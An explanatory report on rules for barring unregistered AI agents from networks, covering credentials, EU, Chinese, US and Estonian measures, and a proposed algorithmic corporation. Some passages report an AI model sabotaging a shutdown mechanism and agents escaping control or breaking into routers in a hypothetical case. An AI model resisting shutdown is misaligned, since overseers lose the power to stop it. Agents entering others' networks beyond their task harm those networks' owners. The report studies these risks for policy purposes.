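# Barring Unregistered AI Agents from Networks: Rules and Enforcement

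## What would it mean to bar unregistered AI agents from a network?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending requests to websites, running code or paying for things, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. A rule barring unregistered agents would let such a system act on a network only if a register kept by a public or private body links it to a person or organisation responsible for its actions. Car registration works on the same principle, since police can use a number plate to find the car's registered keeper. Legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed versions of such a rule. As of October 2026, no country is known to have made it a general rule, though some laws and bills address parts of it.

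Interest in barring unregistered agents has grown along with agent traffic. After a workshop of people from universities, AI companies, and standards and regulatory bodies, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cited a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%. The first figure also includes search-engine crawlers and ordinary scripts, so it does not measure agent traffic alone.

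### The parts of a registration scheme

Every agent runs on a trained model, which is in practice a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Each running copy, with its own task and memory, is an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance narrowly, as corresponding to one user and one history of interaction, so pressing the button to regenerate a chatbot's answer creates a new instance. The paper focuses on instances because two copies of the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions, if one malfunctions or if an attacker hijacks one.

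*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an agent as a configured deployment, meaning a model together with its standing instructions, the tools it may use and the access someone has given it. A single configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and would be accountable for it. Operators are often companies serving many customers, but an operator can also be one person running a downloaded model on a rented computer, who is harder for registration schemes to cover.

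The registry is the list that ties agents to operators. Hadfield and colleagues' design, which came out of the workshop, keeps the operator's name out of ordinary dealings. Each agent carries an identifier that doesn't by itself reveal the operator, and a harmed party can ask the registry to trace it. Because any other agent could copy the identifier, the agent also needs a credential, a digital proof that a stranger can check. Nearly all such proofs rely on public-key signatures.

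A signer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to turn a message into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the two match. A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this works. In this example, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message "2", the signer computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. Anyone who receives the message and signature can then compute 29³ = 24,389, divide by 33 and get the remainder 2, which matches the message. To forge signatures reliably, an impostor would need the 7, and could find it by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy for 33 but far beyond present computers for the numbers of several hundred digits that real systems use.

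A shop that doesn't know an agent still has to find out whose key the agent is using. A registry can use its own key to sign a statement that the agent's public key belongs to an agent that a named firm is responsible for. The shop then needs to trust only the registry. Browsers check websites in much the same way when they open a secure connection.

There are limits to what this proves. Chan and colleagues list three attacks on an ID: altering it in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different instance. Encrypted connections deal with the first and signatures with the second. The third is harder to prevent because a private key is data, and an instance that gets a copy can sign as well as the original. A valid credential also doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave, since, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same weights can produce different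 outputs from the same input.

### Where the idea came from

The science-fiction writer David Brin gave the idea an early popular form in a 2023 *Wired* essay, "Give Every AI a Soul – or Else". He summarised his argument in a blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023). He wrote that nearly everyone assumed AI would come as a corporation's slave, an endlessly spreading blob or a single all-controlling system, and that all three ended in disaster. He proposed giving the most powerful AIs individuality instead, so that each could bear responsibility for its own acts. He also wanted AIs to earn rewards, such as memory and processor space, for exposing their rivals' faults. Separate identity came first in his scheme because AIs must be distinct to compete in this way.

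*IDs for AI Systems* appeared the following year and was more modest. An ID would identify one instance of an AI system and include a document describing the system, a record of past incidents, and links to the instances that created it or that it created. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's access, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. With a common ID, the forums can all report the same agent to the company running it, and the company can shut it down. In another case, a user's agent creates sub-agents to make scam telephone calls, and investigators follow the links between IDs back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably find the user by tracing internet addresses, only more slowly.

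The paper recommends limited experimentation, in which services might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in. It describes much of what a bar would require but does not propose one.

Brin and the ID paper had somewhat different aims. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) later described the difference as one between thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties an agent's actions to a responsible human, much as banks must establish who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes agents from one another as lasting actors with their own goals. Barring unregistered agents requires at least thin identity, though Brin wanted thick identity.

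### What a rule could demand of a shopping agent

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a printer for under £150. The agent compares shops, fills a basket and pays with her card. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes existing systems that browse, make purchases and book travel with minimal human oversight. With no rule in place, the shop may see only a browser session and a valid card.

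The weakest rule requires an agent to declare that it is an agent. A shop then knows it is dealing with software and might ask for a second confirmation. If the agent orders forty printers by mistake, the shop has the card details but doesn't know which system placed the order or who runs it. An agent can also easily leave out the declaration.

A stronger rule requires the operator to register the agent before it acts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) sketches this as one possible route: any agent entering into a contract or transaction would need a formally identified human or organisation legally accountable for all of its actions. The shop with forty unwanted orders could then take the agent's identifier to the registry and get a name. But only the operator has a duty under this rule, and the shop doesn't have to check. In the scheme that Hadfield and colleagues describe, a seller can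 ignore identity altogether, confirm that an identifier exists, or ask for details when the sum is large. An operator who never registered has broken the rule, but its agent's order for a printer still goes through unless somebody notices.

Incentives can also encourage operators to register their agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent an identifier and the next tier brings legal protections that make registering worthwhile for the operator.

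Only the strongest rule bars unregistered agents. It requires the shop, the card company or both to refuse a purchase by any agent without a valid credential. An unregistered agent can reach the checkout, but its purchase fails. Under this rule, most of the work falls on the checkpoint, meaning any service the agent must pass in order to act. The shop has to check credentials, turn away paying customers and take the blame for errors.

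It also has to decide which customers are agents, and this looks like the weakest part of the design. An unregistered agent that passes for a person is never asked for a credential. Chan and colleagues suggest that visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from software, could have to show an agent ID or accept restricted service, but they grant that software has become increasingly good at passing. Stricter tests would affect everyone, and Hadfield and colleagues warn of the friction for people who must prove that they are not AI agents. One way to limit this friction is to require IDs only for consequential acts. According to the ID paper, a requirement makes most sense for large financial transactions and contact with humans, so buying a £150 printer might well not require an ID.

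### Who controls admission

"Network" can mean an organisation's own systems, a large platform or the open internet, and the rule changes character from one to the next.

An organisation can bar unregistered agents from its own systems without any new law. It can list its agents, issue their credentials and cut off any that are not on the list. Few organisations seem to use this power fully. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, and the rest let them borrow employees' credentials. When several agents share a key, the log records that the key was used but not which agent used it.

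The company that owns a large platform, such as a marketplace, a social network or a cloud provider, sets the terms of entry. It can require every agent to register, and it can close the accounts of those that don't. However, it can enforce these rules only on its own platform, as with the forums in the spamming case.

Nobody controls admission to the open internet. Access providers connect customers, hosting firms rent out machines, and each website decides which requests to answer. The closest thing to a central authority is ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, and it does little vetting. Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, observes that most domain registries don't restrict who can register, and that anyone who pays can have a .org name, although the ending was meant to suggest a non-profit. She still thinks a well-managed registry for public-facing agents could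 be built on ICANN's infrastructure. Such a registry would cover only agents that want a public address, because an agent can send requests, and buy a printer, without owning a domain name.

A bar on the open internet would therefore have to consist of many separate refusals. HTTPS, the standard for secure websites, is an encouraging precedent. Chan and colleagues note that it became the norm without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. But website owners have a strong reason to comply, since they lose visitors when a browser shows a warning, while an agent operator who wants to stay anonymous has a reason not to.

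### Two kinds of unregistered agent

All agents without a credential look the same at the checkpoint. Some have an operator who did not register, whether out of ignorance, to save trouble or to hide a fraud. Others may have no operator in control. Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility of AIs that have no human principal and run themselves on poorly monitored machines.

The prospect of a fine can change how negligent or dishonest operators behave before any shop has checked anything, because they have money to lose and perhaps a business to protect. For honest operators, refusal may be too blunt. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home could be shut out of services merely because there is no simple way to register. Chan and colleagues anticipated this problem and pointed to Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of certificates to websites, as a model for people who run their own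 systems, but they left the details to later work.

If nobody controls an agent, there is no one for the threat to deter. Somebody presumably built or launched the agent, and a court might hold that person liable, as it might hold a company liable for agents that slip their limits. Investigators did trace the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 back to OpenAI. But a judgment against the person who launched an agent does not stop the agent from running.

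Arbel and colleagues would partly disagree. They argue that law can give AIs incentives directly, whether or not AIs are conscious, because a competent agent will avoid conduct that brings a sanction if the sanction would set back its goal. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, which would hold money and computing power in its own name that a court could seize. They may well be right about agents inside such a company. But an A-corp must have identifiable human owners, and the law would recognise its acts only when they carry its digital certificate, so the agents it disciplines are already on record. An agent outside this system has no declared property for a court to seize.

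The remaining option is to deny the agent the things it needs. The same paper explains why this might work: an agent needs resources whatever its goal, and an AI cannot run without computing power. Every seller of computing power or payment services is a possible checkpoint, but a single careless one may be enough to keep the agent going. Hadfield and colleagues expect that a rogue agent locked out of ordinary finance might turn to cryptocurrencies, which lack an identity layer and have no significant barrier to entry.

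## Do any laws already require AI agents to register?

As of early October 2026, no law in the European Union, China, the United States or Estonia appears to require AI agents in general to register, or to require shops, platforms or hosting firms to refuse unregistered ones. The EU has passed a registration duty that will apply to a few agents from December 2027. China has begun issuing identity codes to agents under voluntary standards, while the American and Estonian measures are still bills.

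### The European Union's database of high-risk systems

The EU adopted its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Article 49 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk for this purpose, including sorting job applicants, scoring people's credit, marking exams and examining asylum claims. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. A provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a more lenient rule for small firms.

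Few agents fall under this duty, because the Act classifies systems by purpose and has no category for agents. A company selling an agent that ranks job applicants would have to register it, but a company selling one that buys printers would not, even if the agent could spend its user's money without approval. Article 6 also excludes from the high-risk category some systems that perform only a minor or preparatory task within a listed use.

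The database would also do little to help a website decide whether to admit an agent. Each entry covers a product and its provider, so a firm with a hiring agent makes one entry however many copies are running. No copy receives a credential it could show, and the Act doesn't require websites to check for one.

Providers of systems on the list were originally due to comply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties for the uses in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027.

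### What China's Implementation Opinions require

China's main policy document on agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, dates from 8 May 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued it jointly with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. Such "opinions" guide officials and companies, but binding duties normally come from laws and regulations.

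Secondary accounts disagree about whether these Opinions are binding. The wording on registration is tentative. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the three agencies want to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms". These platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents, and record what each agent can do, who developed it, how it runs and which compliance certificates it has. The passage sets no deadline, names no body to run the platforms and sets no penalty for staying off them. It appears in a chapter on technical foundations, next to a sentence about internet addressing, rather than in the later chapter on security.

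A stronger passage in that later chapter covers "sensitive sectors and key industries". The internet regulator and the regulators of each sector are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. Filing means giving a regulator details of a product, so it could amount to compulsory registration. But the passage is addressed to regulators, who are to act in line with existing laws and standards, and it does not list the sectors. A company would have nothing specific to breach until a regulator wrote a rule for its industry.

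Geopolitechs expects the strict treatment to apply to agents that assess financial risk, help with diagnosis, approve government applications or assist courts. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Shopping is on neither list. An agent that buys a printer would probably get the lighter treatment, though one that also handles payments might interest the financial regulators.

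Some English-language summaries nevertheless treat the Opinions as enforceable from 15 July 2026. That date probably comes from a separate measure. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that China's interim rules on human-like AI services would take effect on 15 July, and that two large chatbot services, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, would close their "AI agent" features the same day. These features seem to have been more like companions than software that carries out tasks, since some users cited long-term companionship when they objected to the closure. Readers who saw the word "agent" beside that date could easily have connected it with the Opinions from two months earlier.

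Official descriptions also suggest that the document does not set a binding rule. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the government republished on its website, calls it "implementation guidelines". In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official presented it as a way of carrying out the national "AI+" policy, which aims for a usage rate above 70% for AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The official also named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks, but a government pursuing that target has a reason to avoid requiring every agent to register.

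### China's identity codes

The closest thing in Chinese policy to a working registry comes from the standards bodies. On 26 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China announced GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven documents on how agents connect with one another. The second part covers identity codes and the third covers identity management.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) describes a procedure in which an identity registration service provider must first verify the agent. The provider then opens an account for the agent, allocates it a unique code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Before two agents work together, each authenticates the other, and the result helps determine what each may do.

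The prefix GB/Z shows that China does not require every agent to go through this procedure or every service to insist on it, so the procedure does not amount to a bar on unregistered agents. GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, while GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes all seven documents as guiding technical documents.

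The standards are voluntary, although the language around them can sound mandatory. The ministry writes that agents "shall complete mutual identity authentication" before any interaction. At the June press conference, Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the institute that organised the drafting, said that the series set basic principles and capability thresholds for entry, according to Securities Times' *智能体互联告别“信息孤岛” 市场监管总局发布7项国标*. But because these are guiding documents, "shall" applies only to companies that choose to follow the standard. A company that stays out seems to face no penalty under the standard itself, though it may be harder for its agents to work with agents that use the system.

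The system is nevertheless in use. Lin and Zhang reported for the state-run news site ECNS that organisers issued more than 2,000 codes to agents serving key industries at a July meeting in Beijing to promote the standards. This shows that organisers can issue codes, at least for selected companies, but the share of agents with a code can't be calculated without a count of all those running in China.

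The identity-code standards are voluntary for now, but according to SESEC, the Standardization Administration plans to make them mandatory after recruiting pilot organisations and gathering their feedback. It has given no date. If the standards become mandatory, China's Standardization Law will forbid companies to produce, sell, import or provide products and services that fail them. SESEC warns European firms that every agent operating in China may soon need a Chinese-style identifier.

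Whether a mandatory standard would bar agents without codes depends on its wording. A standard that only set the format of the codes would bind those who issue and use them, but agents without codes could continue to operate. A standard requiring every agent to have a code would exclude agents without one from the lawful market. Even then, the duty would fall first on suppliers, and websites would not have to refuse these agents without a further instruction to do so.

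China's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for wider AI legislation, specific rules for agents and standards for agent identifiers, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* (2026). The plan does not yet specify how an agent would prove its identity or its authority to act for a user. It also aims to raise the adoption of agents and new smart devices from 40% in 2025 to over 90% by 2030, but does not explain how officials will calculate the figure. Of the governments covered here, China's looks the most likely to make registration compulsory for a broad class of agents, and it seems to intend to promote widespread use of agents while it works out how to require registration.

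### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The closest US proposal to a registration rule is the AI AGENT Act, from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and had introduced it as bill 5051 by the end of July. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that he cited the attack on Hugging Face when he presented the bill. Congress has not passed it. The registration details below come from the June draft and may have changed in the bill.

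The draft covers "custodial user agents". DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes these as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, within a documented scope and with authority the user can revoke. A platform is large if it had at least 50 million American customers or subscribers in any of the previous twelve months. An agent's provider, meaning whoever operates or offers it, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition.

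Registration would give agents a right of access to large platforms. Each platform would have to maintain an interface through which registered agents could shop, manage accounts or select content for their users, and would have to give outside agents access equivalent to that of its own agent. It could not legally change the interface to keep an authorised agent out. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, traces this approach to a 1968 ruling that American telephone monopolies had to let customers attach their own devices to the network.

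The purpose of Warner's draft is almost the opposite of barring agents. His main worry is that a big marketplace will shut out rival agents and steer customers towards its own assistant, which serves the marketplace. The draft would limit the reasons a platform may give for refusing an agent. A platform that denied access to its interface would have to report its reasons, and the draft allows for an appeal.

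It is less clear what would happen to an agent whose provider never registered. Biometric Update describes registration as a condition for using the special interface. On that reading, an unregistered shopping agent could still open the marketplace's ordinary website in a browser, and the marketplace could allow or block it. DLA Piper and Goodman describe a wider duty, under which a provider must register before its agent acts as the user's representative at all. An unregistered provider might then face action by the FTC, which would treat violations like breaches of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Under either reading, the marketplace would have no clear duty to identify and block unregistered agents that use its ordinary website.

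If a user in the United States sent the agent that buys a printer for under £150 to a marketplace with 50 million American customers, the agent's provider would have to register, at least for it to use the interface. The draft would not apply if she sent the agent to a small shop. It also would not cover agents that act for nobody, because the definition requires a user's express authorisation.

A registered agent would have to protect its user's data, keep a real-time record of its actions and show that record to the user. It could not favour its provider at the user's expense or hand its authority to another agent without specific permission. The FTC could deregister an agent or provider that broke these rules. To make deregistration take effect quickly, the draft directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop protocols that would let platforms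 check an agent's registration and learn immediately when a user or regulator has withdrawn the agent's authority.

According to Biometric Update, the FTC could base registration on self-attestation, with providers vouching for their own compliance. That would make registering easy for a hobbyist who runs a single agent, but also for a fraudster willing to lie on the form. The draft also provides for independent certifiers. Goodman explains that if anyone took action against a certified provider, the certificate would create a presumption in the provider's favour, which the other side could overturn with evidence. This would give careful providers a reason to pay for an inspection, and the FTC would not have to carry out every inspection itself.

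Goodman doubts that anyone can yet inspect agents well. She says that keeping an agent faithful to its user, and verifying that it has stayed faithful, is a very hard technical problem, and she thinks even cooperative providers may not fully control their agents. If she is right, the register will be better at showing who is responsible for an agent than whether the agent deserves trust. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) has promised a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", but self-attestation is not enough to show that an agent is either.

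The access right could be hard to enforce. Goodman points out that the EU has had difficulty enforcing similar duties against Meta and Apple under its Digital Markets Act. If American platforms also resisted and their interfaces worked badly, providers would gain less from registering and have more reason to send their agents through the platforms' ordinary websites.

The bill's prospects this year look poor. Warner first proposed a related scheme in 2019, which would have let social media users move their data and designate outside services, but Congress never adopted it. In a mid-September interview that appears in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he said Congress could get only "a set of safety protocols" done in the short term. Even that faces resistance from Republicans who follow President Trump in opposing AI regulation. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress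 ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Two other bills in Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the bill would direct NIST to write standards, guidelines and best practices for discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents on the networks of companies and public bodies. Organisations would use these to list their own agents, and doing so would be voluntary except for federal contractors. IANS also quotes Gottheimer as saying that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", but the provisions it describes are much more limited.

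An inventory of this sort is private, so outsiders could not look up an agent in it. But the bill addresses a real problem, which is that a hospital or utility may not know when an employee switches on an agent that uses its network, or when a supplier includes one in its software. A public register would not solve that problem, because an agent can be validly registered and still be one that should not be on that hospital's network. The two kinds of list could complement each other, and the contractor requirement might lead more firms that want government work to keep private inventories.

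The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act relies on liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it days after a Senate hearing on 30 September. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would apply the main federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop them.

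MeriTalk mentions no duty to register, and the bill can work without one when investigators can find the operator by other means. The bill would give operators a stronger motive to control their agents than any registration fee or form. But prosecutors can only prosecute people they can identify, so a register would make liability easier to enforce against those who join it.

### Estonia's agent code

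Estonia's proposal is closer to a number plate system. The bill would introduce a code for registered agents and limit each person to one agent. The limit would stop a single person from filling the register with thousands of entries and make it simple to work out who is responsible for each. But it fits poorly with how people use agents, since someone might want one for shopping and another for work, with separate access to each set of accounts. It would also constrain only registered agents, so a person who wants a thousand could register one, or none, and run the rest without codes.

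Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company with long experience of the country's digital state, raised a more basic objection. It argued that registration achieves nothing without strong authentication, which a credential provides. If a registration code had no credential behind it, a dishonest operator could copy the code of an honest person's agent, and the register would then lead investigators to the wrong person. That could be worse than no register, because the innocent person would have to explain an order that somebody else's agent had placed.

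The objection is strong when it comes to fraud but somewhat overstated otherwise. Honest operators would present their own codes, so a shop could still trace their agents' mistakes. Number plates remain useful even though criminals clone them, but police can stop a car and check that the plate matches the vehicle. A website has no similar way to inspect an agent that sends it a request. Estonia would need to attach a cryptographic credential to the code, as the Chinese standards do, before a shop could safely use the code to decide whether to admit or refuse an agent.

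### The measures compared

| Measure | Who registers what, and with whom | Consequence of not registering | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 49 | Providers register themselves and their high-risk systems in an EU database | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Law; duty postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| China, Implementation Opinions | No general duty; regulators may require filing in sensitive sectors | None stated | Policy guidance, issued 8 May 2026 |
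| China, GB/Z 185-2026 | Agents receive codes from identity registration service providers | None under the standard; agents may be harder to connect | Voluntary guidance; China plans to make the identity-code parts mandatory |
| US, AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents that act for users on large platforms register with the FTC | No right to use the platform interface; possible FTC action | Bill; registration details from the June draft |
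| US, Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations list their own agents under NIST standards; no public register | None for most; federal contractors would have to comply | Bill |
| US, AI Agent Accountability Act | No registration duty reported | Not applicable; liability for hacking instead | Bill |
| Estonia, agent-code bill | A code for registered agents, with one agent per person | Uncertain | Bill |

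## What exactly is registered, when agents can be copied?

Registration schemes differ in what they register. The EU's database lists products, China's standards give codes to agents, and Senator Warner's draft would register the companies that provide agents. The choice makes little difference when a company runs one copy of one agent. Once an agent can copy itself, the choice may determine whether the same job needs one entry or dozens, and whose name a harmed person finds in the register.

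*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, begins with an imagined case from 2030. A future version of Anthropic's Claude offers to speed up a home internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, while others consult a service built on a future OpenAI model, GPT-7. Small agents running on Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, probe the router and look for access points nearby. Amazon's Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with them, and the job takes twenty minutes.

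Three months later the FBI calls. One or more agents found weak routers and entered the default passwords, so the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The records show that something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved a routing, but nobody admits to running it. The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had also consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service whose owner denies responsibility.

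### Five things a registry could list

A registry of models would need only a few entries here: Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and whatever MeshBoost runs on. Each entry would identify a developer. But Anthropic presumably didn't tell Claude to enter a defence contractor's network, and the entry for Qwen would cover every downloaded copy. Hadfield (2026) proposes registering the most advanced models and registering autonomous agents as two separate regimes. That separation seems right, because a government may have good reasons to know who trained a powerful model, but it can't tell from that who used the model on a given day.

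Registering products, as the EU does, would produce about five entries: the Claude assistant, Alexa, the GPT-7 service, MeshBoost and perhaps the Qwen cluster, if somebody sells it as a product. This would help if the fault lay in the design, for example if every copy of the assistant took a default password as permission to log in, but not if one user had given one copy a criminal task.

If each instance had to be registered, the original Claude and its copies would need eighteen entries, and each GPT-7 and Qwen instance would need its own. If a million households made one such request a day, the Claudes alone would add 18 million entries daily. The registry would be very detailed, but most of it would describe instances that had stopped running within the hour. Cancelling the entry of a Qwen agent that had already stopped would achieve nothing.

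One working system, ERC-8004, already gives agents individual entries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines this standard for registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single body controls. Each new agent receives the next serial number as a token that its holder can transfer. The token points to a file describing the agent and its capabilities, although the registrant can leave the pointer blank at first. An individual entry therefore doesn't guarantee that there is one lasting agent behind it. The entry may exist before anyone has described the agent, and someone who buys the token could presumably run a different agent under the old number.

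Registering operators is much simpler than registering agents. The householder needs one entry however many copies the assistant starts, whereas Estonia's limit of one agent per person would require officials to decide whether the original and its seventeen copies were one agent or eighteen. But it can be hard to decide who the operator is. The householder approved the job, Anthropic ran the servers, and the unclaimed Claude seems to have received prompts from both Alexa and MeshBoost. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law, the rules on one party acting for another, lacks adequate tools for AI agents as they are now built and used. A registration law could avoid some of this uncertainty by defining the operator in advance, for example as the holder of the account that starts the agent.

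Finally, a registry could list the legal entities, such as companies, through which agents act. The household's assistant and all its copies would share one entry, and each outside service would have its own. The number of entries would then depend on how many companies people formed, not on how many times they copied an agent.

### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity, the link from an agent's act to a responsible human, can be hard to establish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a single user who tricks a GPT-7 instance into building a network of hijacked devices. The instance starts fifteen Qwen agents to help, and they lead an innocent Claude into a trap. Claude's name would appear in the log, so establishing thin identity would mean tracing the act past Claude and the other agents to the user.

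They think this is essential but not enough. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse to hold only Walmart liable, because the employee could have prevented the harm most easily. Similarly, an agent makes many decisions that no human reviews, and a careful user may have no practical way to prevent a bad one. Penalising that user would deter nobody. The law would then need to penalise the agent itself, which requires thick identity, a way of dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

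A registry has to divide AI agents into separate actors according to their goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, always punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will never deter Betty. If both are content whenever either one succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes while Betty continues to commit them. The law should treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second. Eighteen Claudes with a shared goal resemble the twins in the second case, because if a registrar cancelled the entry of the one that broke in, the other seventeen could continue its work.

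A registry can provide thin identity because officials can check an operator's name, account and key, but they have no comparable way to check an agent's goals. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ends, and an agent can change gradually as its owner updates the model, instructions and stored memory. Experiments offer only hints about whether a model treats its copies as part of itself. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt described them as the only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They may be right, but the same prompt also included a warning that the model would never run again, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having copies.

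Desai and Riedl (2026) doubt that the law needs to discipline agents at all. They argue that modern software engineering already addresses several of the concerns, in ways that may be stronger than the law's methods for disciplining a human agent. They rely particularly on client-server architecture, in which a program must send requests to another computer that can refuse them. On this view, responsibility stays with people and the firms that deploy agents, so thin identity would be enough. This is persuasive for the Claude and GPT-7 instances, which run on company servers and leave records there, but less so for Qwen agents downloaded and run on a private machine.

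### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, to establish both kinds of identity through one registry entry. A human forms the company and discloses who owns it. Later changes of ownership take effect only once the parties record them publicly. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that the government issues the company a secure digital key. The owner passes control of this key to an AI manager, which can then spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.

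In the network case, the original Claude would hold the key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". It would issue each copy a token, a credential with narrower powers. One copy could inspect network settings but not change them, and another could buy services for up to $100. The GPT-7 service could read the settings to give advice. The Qwen agents could look at nearby routers and take notes.

When a copy tries to buy something, the seller checks its signature against the public key in the registry and confirms that the purchase is within the token's limits. The seller doesn't need to know whether it dealt with the same copy yesterday. In a dispute, investigators can trace the token to the master key, and from there to the company and its owner.

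The law would treat any act under the company's credential as the company's own. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise its subagents as separate actors. The owner would normally lose no more than their stake in the company. However, courts could reach the owner's personal assets if the company had too little capital, if the owner had mixed company money with personal funds, or if the company was a cover for fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongful act would also be directly liable.

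This system has a gap where no signature is required. A seller would check a token, but the defence contractor's router required only a password. The law would recognise only acts that carry the company's certificate, so on a literal reading, an agent could sign its contracts but keep a break-in from being attributed to the company by leaving it unsigned. Legislators would need to let courts attribute unsigned acts to an A-corp on ordinary evidence, such as network logs. Without such a provision, the system would trace the household's purchases well but might not explain build 3847.20b.

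### Would the company behave as one actor?

Arbel and colleagues expect incentives to make the AIs inside an A-corp share a goal, which the registry entry itself would not do. If a subagent causes harm, a court can seize the company's money and computing power, so the manager has a reason to give broad powers only to AIs it expects to share its goals.

In the paper's example, one Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. Istanbul-Claude holds the key to the company's resources. It might let Copenhagen-Claude research airport cars, then book one, and allow it more only as confidence grows. Copenhagen-Claude might accept because it can do nothing without those resources. Where a manager judges badly, selection among companies is supposed to correct the problem. A company whose agents compete to spend its money will run out, leaving companies whose agents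 cooperate. The paper concludes that the surviving companies would act as coherent agents, even though no official had examined an AI's goals.

The argument depends on how much the company has to lose. Suppose a court can take at most the company's assets, *A*, and investigators catch a given wrong with probability *p*. If the company keeps the gain from the wrong, *g*, the wrong is profitable on average whenever *g* is greater than *p × A*. For an A-corp with $1,000 and a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $200, so a $300 fraud is still profitable on average. A minimum capital requirement would help, but it would also make A-corps more expensive for honest households.

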